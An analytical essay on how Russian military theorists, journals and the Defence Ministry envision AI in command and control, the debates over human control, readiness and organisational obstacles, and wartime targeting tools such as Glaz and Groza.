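# How Russian military theorists envision AI in command, and what this means for arms control

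## Who writes Russian military theory, and how should it be read?

Russian military theory is the body of writing in which officers, defence scientists and officials argue about how Russia should prepare for war and fight it. Over the past decade, the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in headquarters, nuclear deterrence and the contest over information has become one of its main subjects. Russians treat the field as a science. *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* (McDermott, 2021) quotes a definition of military science (*voennaya nauka*) that covers the nature of war, the building of armed forces and the methods of commanding troops in peace and war. Two Soviet officers described it in 1977 as "the science of future war". It is hard to learn from this literature what limits on military AI Russia might accept, because government policy and one colonel's opinion can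 appear in much the same language.

### Where the debate happens

Most of the debate appears in one monthly journal, *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), founded in 1918 and directly subordinate to the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces. According to the Max Planck Digital Library, it was classified until 1989; it is now free to read online. *Defining Russian Military Science* (Bartles, 2021) lists its contributors as mostly senior officers and military academics, and past contributors include leaders of the Defence Ministry and the General Staff. *What Does the Russian Army Think About its War in Ukraine?* (Minic, 2023) draws on all sixteen issues from March 2022 to June 2023 and describes officers addressing both their peers and the country's highest leaders. Those leaders do seem to read the journal, since analysts at the American research organisation CNA (2025)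 report that political as well as military elites read such journals widely.

The General Staff Academy teaches the most senior officers, and its head, Colonel General Zarudnitsky, writes about AI himself. The General Staff's Center for Military-Strategic Research, which Minic places at the academy, is more directly involved in policy. McDermott (2021) writes in *Chief of General Staff Gerasimov Takes Over Russia's Academy of Military Sciences* that the center helps formulate military doctrine and shapes the scenarios for exercises. A study of Russian strategists by CEPA, a Washington think tank, names the center among the likely drafters of the 2020 and 2024 nuclear doctrines.

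The Academy of Military Sciences is an association of about 3,300 military scientists, founded in 1994. Its members elected Valery Gerasimov, then chief of the General Staff, as their president in December 2020. The academy also does commissioned work. Its previous president reported 12 major projects and more than 150 smaller ones in 2001 alone, for clients that included the Security Council, parliament and the Defence Ministry, according to FBIS's *Directory of RF Defense Related Agencies and Personnel* (2003), a US government reference work.

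The Defence Ministry also has numbered research institutes. The 46th studies which weapons Russia should develop and buy. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) describes the institute's former head, Major General Vasily Burenok, as one of the few Russian authors to have written seriously and at length on military AI. The 3rd has reportedly built a system that models combat for the ground and airborne forces. People from such institutes know the technology better than most generals do, but they also advise the ministry on what to fund, so their forecasts can serve as arguments for particular programmes.

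Civilian arms control experts form a smaller, separate group. Many work at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, or at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. The two institutions jointly published IMEMO's *Strategic Review 2025* (2026), edited by Alexei Arbatov, so the group is still publishing. Two of its terms matter here. Verification means checking, through inspection, data or observation, whether a state is keeping an arms control commitment. A confidence-building measure, such as a notification, an information exchange or a hotline, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapons.

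### How much authority each text carries

| Rank | Kind of text | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presidential decrees, doctrines, official concepts | What the Russian state has adopted |
| 2 | Statements by ministers, the chief of the General Staff, and diplomats speaking for Russia | What the leadership wants others to know or believe |
| 3 | Articles in *Military Thought* and similar journals | One author's argument; in bulk, the range of military opinion |
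| 4 | Commentary by civilian experts and pundits | Options and criticisms in circulation outside the ministry |

A text's rank measures how far it commits the state. The Military Doctrine (*Военная доктрина Российской Федерации*, President of the Russian Federation, 2014) ranks highest because it describes itself as a system of officially adopted views and Vladimir Putin approved it. This level also includes the Defence Ministry's 2022 concept on AI in weapons, but little else on AI. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, could point to only one public ministry document that dealt with AI across the armed forces.

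Ministerial statements are more plentiful and more current. In November 2026 deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the ministry's new digital services for sharing the battlefield picture, known together as Svod, were in use to some extent in all six of Russia's groupings of forces. In the interview, *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства* ("AI has already become a factor of military superiority") (Sotak, 2026), he also insisted that Svod does not automate the command of troops. His statements are good evidence of how the ministry defines Svod, but weaker evidence of how well it works, since he is the official in charge of it.

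Gerasimov's yearly speeches to the Academy of Military Sciences belong on the same level, and foreign readers have often misread them. Johnson (2019) analyzes the March 2019 speech in *General Gerasimov on the Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy*. Russia's doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014 already included the use of forces beyond its borders, though headlines presented the speech's "strategy of limited actions" abroad as new. Johnson advises treating such speeches as updates on ideas already in development and checking them against exercises, procurement and operations.

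Bartles compares a Russian journal article to an essay by a Western officer in a Western journal, which nobody would take for the position of the officer's government. Authors in *Military Thought* contradict one another, sometimes rudely. Minic cites a colonel who in late 2022 dismissed as "insignificant" the thoughts of the head of the General Staff's own research centre on network structures. Reading enough of the journal can show the limits of respectable opinion.

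*Military Thought* has published official drafts, including a new military doctrine in May 1992, as FPRI's *Chief of Russia's General Staff Academy Speaks Out* (1993) describes. Private arguments can also become policy. Burenok led research on using precision strikes to manage escalation, and the idea later entered doctrine. An article on AI may therefore be an early sign of where policy is going, but readers can't tell from the article alone. The only safe test is whether the idea later appears in a higher-ranking document.

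Expert commentary ranks fourth and last because it commits nobody to anything. A CEPA study goes further and argues that the best-known public strategists mostly justify what the Kremlin has already decided. But it also records a real dispute, in which Sergey Karaganov has called for nuclear strikes as a tool of deterrence, while Fyodor Lukyanov and Ivan Timofeev warn that escalation could run out of control or leave Russia a pariah. Expert commentary is still useful for arms control, since civilian specialists can discuss compromises that no serving officer would propose in print.

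### What secrecy, censorship and translation do to the evidence

Much of the Russian discussion of AI is not public. In 2023, Bendett noticed that public military writing contained almost nothing about generative AI, although Russian military researchers were closely following advances in neural networks. He concluded that more detailed and current arguments probably exist in classified form. The near absence of a topic from the journals is therefore poor evidence that the Russian military is uninterested in it.

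The war has also reduced the number of open sources. Goble (2024) reports in *Moscow Shuttering Independent Military Media* that two independent military weeklies stopped appearing, one in March 2022 and the other in January 2024. McDermott relied on both for his 2021 account of the General Staff's research centre and Gerasimov's plans, so a researcher repeating that work today would have less material.

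Russian officers still criticize the military, within limits. CEPA describes officers who avoid contradicting the official line and write "veiled criticism" instead. Minic found writers in the wartime *Military Thought* franker than that suggests. They acknowledged poor preparation, flawed forecasts and weaknesses relative to the Ukrainian army, but every one of them blamed the West for the war. This suggests that technical complaints about command, drones or software deserve a fair amount of trust, because officers can make them at tolerable risk. Unanimity on political questions is much weaker evidence of what officers believe. The same caution applies to a second study from CNA (2025), which found that the war had reinforced old Russian fears of an American air and missile attack without changing them. CNA reads this as conviction, and it may well be, but writers who had changed their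 minds would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Western translation also distorts the picture of Russian military theory. Two retired officers, Chekinov and Bogdanov, published 13 articles in *Military Thought* between 2010 and 2017, which Thomas (2020) says had a major impact on how Western analysts understood the Russian way of war. Minic counted around a hundred articles on military science in the sixteen issues he studied. If the journal published them at a similar rate in the earlier period, the pair wrote about one in fifty.

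The best-known misreading concerns "hybrid war." After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, many Western writers described the operation as a Russian theory of hybrid war put into practice. Bartles searched a dictionary of terms compiled from two decades of *Military Thought* and found no discussion of the phrase before late 2015. One of the journal's three definitions was borrowed from an American, Frank Hoffman. If a Russian theory of hybrid war had guided the annexation, some trace of it would probably have appeared in the journal beforehand.

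### Command, cybernetics and the single commander

The Russian word for command, *upravlenie*, covers directing troops and weapons as well as what English speakers call control and management. Soviet engineers used the same word when they took up cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations steer themselves by feedback. In those terms, the work of a headquarters is a control problem in which reports come in, a decision goes out, and news of the result is used to correct the next decision.

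As early as 1959, Colonel Anatoly Kitov, who had headed the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, proposed a national computer network to serve both the armed forces and the civilian economy. The ministry rejected the proposal and Kitov lost his post, but the ambition to automate staff work survived. In 1972 V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov published *Idea, Algorithm, Decision*, a book on military decision-making and automation. The long-sought automated command and control system (ACCS), a single digital network linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, descends from this work.

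By the 1990s cybernetics had contributed to a new discipline, military systemology, which McDermott traces through the work of the American historian Jacob Kipp. Its theorists model an army as a set of connected systems and look for the parts, in both enemy and friendly forces, whose loss would disable the rest. Command is an obvious candidate, which is why Russian writing about AI moves so easily between speeding up Russian headquarters and paralysing an opponent's.

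It is debatable how much these authors trust calculation. In Minic's view, part of the elite has long wanted an infallible system of prediction, and the failures of 2022 strengthened that wish. He points to the supercomputer that the ministry's command centre received in 2014 to forecast wars. Others in the same tradition are sceptical. General Makhmut Gareev, who founded the Academy of Military Sciences, called military forecasting a labour of Sisyphus. Burenok argued in 2021 that combat situations never repeat, so no set of algorithms could cover every case.

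The engineers also had to design their machines to fit one-man command (*edinonachalie*). Under the armed forces' service regulations, a commander has full authority over his subordinates and is personally responsible to the state for everything his unit does. The early Red Army split that authority between commanders and political commissars, and the Soviet leadership finally ended this division in October 1942. Staffs may calculate, draft and advise, but only the commander decides. Russian military lawyers are still working out the boundary between commanders and staffs. Glukhov, in *Орган военного управления vs командир (начальник)* ("Military command body vs commander"), argues that the law should distinguish commanders from the command bodies under them because their powers differ.

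In this scheme, AI does staff work very quickly. Burenok described automation as so far only a means of preparing information for the commander's decision, and ministry officials say, in Bendett's summary, that the final decision always rests with the human commander. This principle has older roots and a narrower purpose than Western debates on the ethics of autonomous weapons, though it may remind foreign readers of them. It establishes who is responsible, but not how much that person must understand about the machine's recommendation or how long he must have to consider it.

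### In, on and out of the loop

English-language debates sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot attack until he decides. The clearest example is the operator of a remotely controlled drone who watches the camera feed and releases the bomb himself.

A person is *on the loop* when the machine chooses and acts by itself while he watches and can stop it. Russia's Bylina jamming system picks out radars and radio stations, decides how to jam them and sends the orders to jamming units automatically, according to news reports that Chatham House summarised in 2021. An officer who supervised Bylina and could cancel its orders would be on the loop.

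When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the machine is running. An example would be an attack drone that flies without a radio link, searches for tanks and strikes whatever its software classifies as one.

The Defence Ministry's public position keeps people in the loop. Bendett also found Russian military authors who expect the human role to shift towards monitoring the decisions of robotic systems, and some experts who think machines will eventually make combat decisions. The distinction between these roles can blur in practice, since an officer who approves targets faster than he can check them is still formally in the loop. Bendett doubts whether operators will be able to keep making correct decisions as combat speeds up.

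## What work do Russian theorists want AI to do in command?

Russian theorists mostly want AI in command to turn raw sensor data into a usable picture of the battlefield, and to forecast how a battle is likely to go so that a commander can choose between plans. AI would do both jobs within the automated command and control system (ACCS). The theorists disagree about whether AI should be limited to these jobs or eventually take over some of the commander's work.

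The ACCS described in the military journals is a set of linked command and information systems, with their software, equipment and workstations, at every level of the hierarchy. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the routine work the system should automate. It would continuously collect, process and display data on the situation. It would also receive, evaluate and pass on orders, alerts and targeting instructions, and document everything as it happens. The purpose is to cut the time between finding a target, assessing the situation, giving an order and striking. CSIS compares the idea to the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American services.

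A network like this can exist without AI. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) explain in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* that the most developed Russian systems are expert systems, which apply rules that programmers wrote in advance and do not learn. The military also wanted faster command long before AI became fashionable. Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* describes how reforms that began in 2008 cut the number of stages an order passes through from 16 to 5. Defence Ministry writings now present AI as an "intelligent component" that would sit on top of the existing network and draw on all its data.

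### One target, from detection to strike

The journals describe the chain in general terms, so this example is invented. A reconnaissance drone flies over a wood where an enemy self-propelled howitzer is parked under a camouflage net.

The first task is detection. For example, a neural network picks out a howitzer in drone video and reports its type and position. Similar networks analyze radar signals and underwater sound. Russian writers consider AI more advanced at detection than at any later step.

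Headquarters then has to assess the sighting. It may also have a radio intercept, a radar track of recent shells and a scout's report, and somebody must work out whether they all concern the same gun and whether it will still be there in ten minutes. Kuklin (2025), of the Mikhailovskaya artillery academy, addresses this stage in *Analysis of Reconnaissance Information About Enemy Objects Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. He offers methods for automatically finding important, highly mobile targets in reconnaissance reports, because hitting them in time can strongly affect the outcome of a battle. He calls this a "creative" task, a word that comes up often in the Russian debate and here refers to the everyday judgement of an intelligence officer.

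Software then assesses the howitzer alongside the other known targets and the weapons in range, and recommends which weapon should hit which target. The commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, and the network passes his order to the firing unit. *On the Issue of Managing the Complex Defeat of the Enemy* (Kolisnichenko, Kotov and Markelov, 2025) considers bringing artillery fire, mines, electronic warfare and air defence under a single control system. Software in such a system might recommend jamming the howitzer's radio instead of shelling the howitzer.

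Finally, a battery fires, or a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) dives on the gun. AI may be used again here, because vision software can guide the munition through the end of its flight. The drone films the result, and the network records it and updates its picture of the battlefield.

The commander formally makes the decision to strike, but only after software has chosen which targets to show him and in what order. Sometimes other software then picks the exact point to hit. Judging how much control he has would therefore also require looking at the stages before and after his decision.

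Russian units do not yet have this whole chain. CSIS finds no complete ACCS at the tactical level, and Svod and other wartime systems cover only parts of the chain.

### Forecasts, plans and paperwork

In the ministry's scheme, "predictive decision support" software uses the network's data on both sides to estimate how an engagement will develop. CSIS gives the depth and speed of an advance and the expected losses as typical outputs. The system then maps possible courses of action for Russian forces and for the enemy. A commander planning a river crossing could compare three crossing points and see that one is predicted to allow the fastest advance but with the heaviest losses.

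This work suits the Russian staff tradition of trying to express the balance between two forces in numbers, a calculation called the correlation of forces. Some theorists treat AI as one more coefficient in it. Puranen and Kukkola cite articles, including one by General Staff Academy head Zarudnitsky, that suggest AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. That threefold range looks more like a guess than a measurement, and an error of that size could change a planning model's prediction from defeat to victory.

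Russian theorists also consider uses for AI well above the battlefield level. Zarudnitsky, as quoted by Fink, wants self-learning AI in everything from intelligence and weapons control to strategic forecasting. In the fourth issue of *Military Thought* for 2023, Gnilomyodov discussed using decision-support systems to monitor the military-political situation. Leonov, Pronin and Trushchenkov proposed in 2024 to "intellectualise" the planning of weapons purchases. These tasks are very different from finding a howitzer, and most involve forecasts that nobody can check for years.

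The most practical proposal is to use AI for paperwork. An analysis reported by CSIS found that when commanders plan and carry out missions, they spend over 55 percent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents, leaving the rest for making decisions and coordinating troops. Software that wrote routine orders and reports could therefore speed up a headquarters considerably, even if it never recommended targets.

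### Burenok's early statement

Vasily Burenok, then president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and a former head of the ministry's weapons-planning institute, made the case for military AI in the April 2021 issue of *Military Thought*. Fink's detailed review of the article shows that Burenok had high hopes for the technology but also many concerns about it.

He begins by complaining that Russian journalists and military writers habitually used "AI" for almost any system with a few programmed commands. He thinks this is harmful because people who mistake automation for AI may never build real AI, which is far harder to create than the most complex control system.

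Burenok counts a computer as "real" AI only if it can make decisions under serious uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, while the situation keeps changing. It must also learn and adapt, and reprogram itself when it meets a situation that its algorithms do not cover. By this standard, an ACCS that follows fixed rules is only automation, however large it grows. Burenok still expects military AI to be specialised, because he thinks a system with the full range of human abilities would cost too much to create and would work less efficiently than a narrow one.

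He also thinks weapons will be easier to automate than headquarters, because a weapon has a limited task, while a commander has to work with incomplete information in situations that never repeat.

Even so, Burenok lists many uses for AI. It could monitor the condition of equipment and prevent accidents, run robots with varying degrees of autonomy, and combine reconnaissance from many sources into one picture. In headquarters, it could draw up commands as the situation develops and forecast the enemy's actions. He also includes cyberattack and cyberdefence, propaganda and counter-propaganda, supply planning and the choice of future weapons.

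He sees armed forces around the world concentrating on three of these uses. The first is combining intelligence to identify threats and targets. The second is controlling groups of robots, including air and sea swarms and small satellites. The third is what he calls optimal target distribution, in which software decides which targets matter most and helps plan what the troops do next. Further ahead, he imagines AI running on quantum computers and designing new materials, weapons and strategies.

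Before any of this works, he argues, researchers need to solve five problems:

- They have to collect political, military, technical and psychological knowledge and put it into a form a computer can use.
- They have to model the ways people reason about combat from mixed information.
- They have to let people and machines talk in ordinary language, including when someone gives an informal order with lives at risk.
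- They have to build planning algorithms that keep absorbing new data on the enemy, terrain and weather.
- They have to make systems that go on learning while in use.

Current language models, which appeared after Burenok wrote, have made the third problem much smaller. The first two remain difficult because much of what an experienced officer knows has never been written down.

Fink also notes that the theorist describes both the United States and China as putting great effort into AI, but discusses only American programmes, and those briefly. The theorist avoids comparing them with Russian ones, perhaps out of tact, since Russia's civilian AI sector lagged behind those of both countries.

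Burenok ends the article by warning that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path" whose consequences nobody yet fully understands. Yet his definition of AI includes the ability to reprogram itself in an unforeseen situation. The two passages suggest that he wanted Russia to develop the technology but was reluctant to let it act without constraints. In *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, published the same year, Burenok (2021) identified eight problems in making such systems comply with the laws of war.

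### How far should "intellectualisation" go?

Russian writers call the next step after automation "intellectualisation" (*intellektualizatsiya*). Cautious writers use the word for smarter staff software, while more ambitious ones expect machines to take over work that people have always regarded as creative. Bendett describes the ambitious version as one in which people would mainly watch the battlefield, analyse the decisions of robotic systems and monitor the release of attack commands.

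Speed is the most obvious argument for going that far. In 2020 the deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency that funds risky military technology, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. Ministry researchers make a related case about headquarters, citing the mental and psychological limits of human decision-makers and the mass of unstructured data that somebody has to turn into usable knowledge. They say that humans set the goals today but could hand over more functions as AI systems grow.

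Some theorists have ambitious expectations of AI. Puranen and Kukkola quote Riabchuk, who wrote in 2020 that AI would turn battle into a contest between "combat systems". Others expect cheap, fully autonomous robots that resist manipulation and operate on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Even the enthusiasts usually expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years, and most dismiss the idea of humanoid "terminators".

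One reply from writers who want AI to remain an aid is that its training is too narrow. According to Bendett, some in the ministry argue that a neural network learns from examples limited by what experts know and what official manuals contain, so it will miss the risky, inventive solutions that good commanders find under pressure. They believe a lifetime of human experience cannot fit into a computer program, even in principle.

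This argument is weaker than it looks. A network trained on manuals will tend to reproduce them, but developers can also let a system play through millions of simulated battles, where it may find moves that no manual contains. If the simulation is unrealistic, however, the system may recommend plans that work there but not in a real war. The sceptics' conclusion could still be right for that reason.

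The risk of deception is a more serious objection. In *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, Zatsarinny and Ivanov (2025) warn that an opponent could tamper with training data or attack the model itself, which contradicts the hope that future robots will resist manipulation. They want reference models, carefully selected datasets and wide-ranging experiments to make military AI more robust. An enemy who learns which features a classifier relies on can build decoys to match, and if every headquarters runs the same software, the same decoys will fool all of them.

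Zatsarinny and Ivanov also stress that people cannot fully explain a neural network's results. They conclude that Russia will have to overhaul its standards, certification procedures and safety assessments to make such systems understandable and predictable. A commander who cannot find out why the software ranks one target above another can only trust the ranking or ignore it.

Responsibility makes that choice harder. Under one-man command, the officer answers for the result whoever or whatever advised him. Luzin, in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, fears that officers will follow the machine's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility, and he says that Russian military theorists recognise the danger. He thinks officers could also ignore the software altogether because it seems to them cut off from the realities of war. Either reaction would be sensible for an officer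 in a system that punishes mistakes, but the official scheme assumes careful human judgement.

Luzin also sees a risk that automation will move decisions up the chain of command. When Russian peacekeepers left their Volga base in autumn 2020 to fly to Nagorno-Karabakh, the national defence command centre in Moscow directed their transfer to the airfield. A better network would make this kind of control easier, and could overload senior commanders with information while junior officers wait for instructions.

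A last objection is that depending on a complex network makes an army easier to paralyse. Lieutenant General Serzhantov and two co-authors argued in *Military Thought* no. 6 of 2022 (translated in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, 2022) that the more complex a high-technology opponent's command system is, the more vulnerable elements it has. Yet Puranen and Kukkola cite Serzhantov and one of those co-authors, Terentyev, among the writers who think AI can decisively improve the speed and precision of command. A finished Russian ACCS would have the same weakness that Serzhantov and his co-authors see in a Western network.

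The war in Ukraine has made the fragility of command harder to ignore. Ryzhov and Vdovenko (2025), in *On the Question of Combat Stability of the Control System*, draw on the fighting to propose ways to keep headquarters working and help command posts survive. Both work at the General Staff Academy, so this concern has reached the top of Russian military education.

The two camps differ less on principle than their language suggests. Both want faster command, but the cautious writers expect to save time in preparing decisions, while the ambitious ones see the human decision itself as the delay. For planning an operation, the figures on paperwork support the cautious camp, since a headquarters could save a lot of time without giving up any decisions. Those figures have little bearing on stopping a missile or a drone swarm, where an officer may have only seconds. The case for letting machines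 decide is strongest there, which is why its supporters prefer to talk about robots and fires.

Official statements currently support the cautious view. The ambitious view appears mainly in journal articles and expert comment, but serving and retired officers can argue in print for a much smaller human role, and some of them see the present arrangement as a stage of development.

Compared with much of the earlier literature, the 2025 articles also deal more with practical problems such as standards, certification, reconnaissance reports and the survival of command posts. *Providing Research on the Prospects for the Development of Automated Control Systems* (Kezhaev, Makarov and Sazykin, 2025) is about the organisation of research on such systems. These few articles cannot prove a trend, and sweeping forecasts still appeared in 2024. But three years of war would be a plausible reason for theorists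 to spend less time on the distant future.

### How ready is the technology?

CSIS reports a Russian assessment that measures the gap between the two jobs in technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA devised and many governments have adopted. At level 1, a technology is a basic idea. By level 3, laboratory experiments support the idea. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. A Science Ministry order of February 2023 sets out Russia's own civilian version of the scale.

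| Type of AI | Military rating | What it would do in command |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, sensor fusion and signal analysis | 6–9 | Recognise targets, combine sensor data, guide munitions |
| Language processing | 1–3 | Draft documents, search them by meaning, support decisions based on text |

CSIS attributes the ratings to "the Russian military" in its summary and to "Russian assessments" in the main text. They are best read alongside the journal literature, as specialists' judgements rather than official certification. The upper range covers everything from a promising prototype to a weapon that units use every day.

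The low rating for language, 1 to 3, reflects what the Russian military has adapted and approved more than what language models can do. Russia's Transport Ministry, in a register of AI technologies in its sector, puts chatbots at level 8 and decision-support systems at level 7. Its ratings measure something different, because a railway chatbot can make an occasional mistake about a timetable, while a military system has to handle secret documents and understand what an order means in context. CSIS found that the Russian forces had no certified language tools of this kind in operational use.

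That could change quickly. CSIS expects the military to adapt Russian models such as GigaChat and YandexGPT, or foreign models that anyone can download, and run them on closed networks. CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the ministry and large Russian technology companies. It thinks the models are more likely to arrive through civilian engineers working informally, so official ratings may lag behind what some headquarters are already trying.

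Russian AI is currently most mature in the software that works closest to the weapon. Software that helps a munition recognise a vehicle is far ahead of software that could read reports and help a commander think. Numerical forecasting doesn't fit neatly into this comparison because it can run without a language model, but much of what a headquarters knows exists only as text. Russia therefore has furthest to go in achieving the official vision of AI as a thoughtful staff assistant.

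### Standards, questionnaires and missing parts

A. A. Protasov and his co-authors discuss the technical standards for automated command systems in *Military Thought* no. 3 of 2025, and CSIS uses their article to sort those standards into categories. The ministry began by writing standards in the early 2000s, and these now cover terminology, system architecture, information management and communications. In 2013 it adopted the Russian operating system Astra Linux as the common platform. These steps gave developers shared rules but did not produce a working network.

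According to CSIS, the delays to the ACCS start before anyone writes code. Developers need to know what information each headquarters uses, who supplies it and in what form. They are supposed to learn this from an "information survey", which still relies heavily on paper questionnaires sent to a wide range of organisations. The answers come back late and are inconsistent. Several bodies own parts of the data, but nobody is clearly accountable for all of it. As a result, design work often begins without a reliable account of what users need.

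CSIS also finds that the standards that should prevent this are partly out of date. They are unclear about how to carry out or document a survey, and they don't meet newer needs in cybersecurity, data management and connecting different systems. AI makes these failures more serious, because a conventional program with poor data may only lack a function, while a neural network will learn from the poor data and still give confident answers.

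CSIS concludes that Russia's main difficulties are organisational. It describes state research institutes that are good at missiles and electronic warfare but lack the people and working habits for modern software. Luzin reports incompatible systems, unavoidable paperwork and distrust within the hierarchy, all similar problems from the early 2020s. He noted that the 27th Central Research Institute, the ministry's main institute for such systems, was offering an applied mathematician 30,000 to 40,000 roubles a month, or about $400 to $540 at the time.

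Zatsarinny and Ivanov put more emphasis on equipment. They argue that Russia has almost no hardware or software of its own that developers could trust in critical systems, and that most Russian AI work still depends on foreign platforms. They want more supercomputing power and better-trained specialists. They belong to a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences that works on these technologies, so they have some interest in asking for more computers. Their diagnosis and the organisational one could both be right, since more computing power would not fix organisational problems such as a survey conducted on paper.

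### How Chinese theorists differ

Chinese officers write much more ambitiously about many of the same technologies. Puranen and Kukkola compared publications from both countries between 2014 and October 2024. They found that both sides expect AI to speed up command and improve autonomous weapons, and measure themselves against the United States. But Chinese writers see AI as defining a new form of warfare, which they call "intelligentised", while Russian writers generally fit it into older ideas about automation, information superiority and the balance of forces.

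Russian and Chinese authors differ most clearly on command. Russian authors usually give AI a supporting role and seldom endorse a merger of human and machine. Many Chinese authors look forward to "hybrid intelligence", in which commanders and AI work as one system. The commander would set broad goals, and the software would supply several plans for him to choose from and develop. The Chinese theorists Hu and Sun expect drones and small swarms to fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s. In a later phase, they imagine AI commanding whole formations.

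Chinese theorists also expect AI to change how armies are organised, with shifting groups of people and machines replacing large units and expensive platforms. Russian writers hardly discuss this. One-man command may be part of the reason, because holding a single officer responsible is hard to reconcile with a headquarters where nobody can tell which part of a decision was human.

The contrast has limits. Chinese military strategy documents say much less about AI than the theorists do, and Russia's advocates of intellectualisation would agree with much of what appears in Chinese journals. Russia also increasingly depends on Chinese technology. Zatsarinny and Ivanov note that in January 2025 the Russian government and the state-controlled bank Sberbank were told to cooperate more with China on AI. Puranen and Kukkola think closer cooperation could bring the two countries' ideas together,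 probably on Chinese terms, but they expect Russian traditionalism and great-power pride to hinder this.

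## How has the war in Ukraine changed Russian practice and thinking?

The war pushed the Russian military to settle for separate battlefield tools instead of the single command network its theorists had been designing for two decades. The most widely used of these tools did little more than map what drones spotted and pass it to the artillery. By November 2026, however, the Defence Ministry was running combat trials of AI that recommends targets and a weapon to use on each.

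### A network that never reached the infantry

For years, the ministry's intended tactical layer for the automated command and control system (ACCS) was the Unified Tactical-Level Control System (ESU TZ, from its Russian initials). ESU TZ was meant to link units through secure radios, onboard computers and data links so that they all shared one live picture of the fighting. According to CSIS, troops reportedly used it in the Kavkaz 2016 exercises, and it had reached production by 2018. Reports from the field then described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and weak resistance to jamming.

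Alexei Leonkov (2026), a military commentator writing in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, blames the design. He compares it to a computer strategy game, in which the player clicks on a map to send a squad where the enemy doesn't expect it and can check his soldiers' condition. It would have required re-equipping the whole army, from armoured vehicles to radios. The project cost hundreds of millions of roubles, and the infantry never got a usable tool. His account fits the failures in the field, because a shared map depends on data from individual units and has large gaps when only half of a brigade's vehicles are connected.

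Russian soldiers in Ukraine filled those gaps with civilian apps. They marked targets and gun positions on AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat platform for gamers. Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through VPNs because they had nothing comparable. In early 2025, a doctored copy of AlpineQuest circulated through unofficial channels and leaked its users' locations, contacts and files.

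By then Russian military scholars were admitting in print that the forces still had no full-scale system for managing drones. They put Russia 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which was already using its Delta system in the field. CSIS concludes that Russia no longer gives priority to building one comprehensive network. This fairly describes current efforts, but Russia has not abandoned the goal. *Military Thought* was still publishing on ACCS standards in 2025, and Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister in charge of digital development, still speaks of automated command as a system in its own right. The ministry seems to have postponed the comprehensive network while it deals with more urgent problems.

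### Glaz and Groza

The best-documented new tools are two programs, Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm"), which turn drone video into targeting data for artillery. Nobody has publicly identified the developer. CSIS dates the software to 2023 and its first trials with units to early 2024. By August 2025, the software was fairly widespread among drone crews, artillery batteries and reconnaissance teams.

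A strike with Glaz and Groza goes like this:

1. A drone operator searches the ground with Glaz running on the drone's controller. When he finds a target, he puts the crosshair on it and clicks once.
2. Glaz works out the target's coordinates from the drone's telemetry and sends them to a teammate with a tablet running Groza.
3. The target appears on Groza's map. Groza calculates range, direction and barrel elevation from stored firing tables.
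4. The fire direction officer sends these figures to the guns.
5. When the first round lands, the drone operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza turns the difference into a correction.

According to CSIS, this loop has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes, because crews no longer have to work out positions by hand and read corrections over the radio. The loop doesn't require AI. One person picks the target, another passes on the fire mission, and software calculates the geometry and ballistics in between. The cautious theorists expected to save time in preparing decisions rather than in making them, and they could cite this loop as evidence.

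Russian drone units were competing for radio frequencies and jamming one another, so Groza now also has a module that lets them reserve frequencies, plan flight routes that account for radio visibility and keep an inventory of their drones. A companion program, ZOV Maps, replaces AlpineQuest.

The ministry began teaching Glaz and Groza while they were still imperfect. The Mikhailovskaya artillery academy has put both on its curriculum, and a drone school called Arkhangel includes them in a ten-day course. CSIS sees this as typical of Russia, which often trails Ukraine in inventing tools but quickly spreads the ones that work. Practice had also drifted far from the official plan. The ministry had chosen Astra Linux for its command systems, but the troops' fire-control software ran on Windows laptops and Android tablets.

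### Drones and the data they bring back

Drones explain much of this change in priorities. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, said in an interview reported by CSIS that drones carry out up to 80 percent of all fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. CSIS's summary states the 80 percent figure as fact, but it comes from a senior officer whose branch benefits from the claim. The figure is also an upper limit, and it measures the share of missions rather than damage, though one mission may be a single small drone and another a barrage of forty shells. Even if the true share is much lower, drones now do enough of the fighting that software for managing them is more useful to Russian commanders than a better-connected headquarters.

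Drones also record what they do, and in 2025 the ministry began to collect the results systematically. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a single database of enemy losses to drones, apparently in the middle of the year. In late August the ministry released a video in which staff at the command post of the "Center" grouping, one of Russia's six groupings of forces in the war, showed him software that gathers operators' reports and analyses them automatically. CSIS thinks the video was probably partly propaganda but still gives a useful glimpse of the work.

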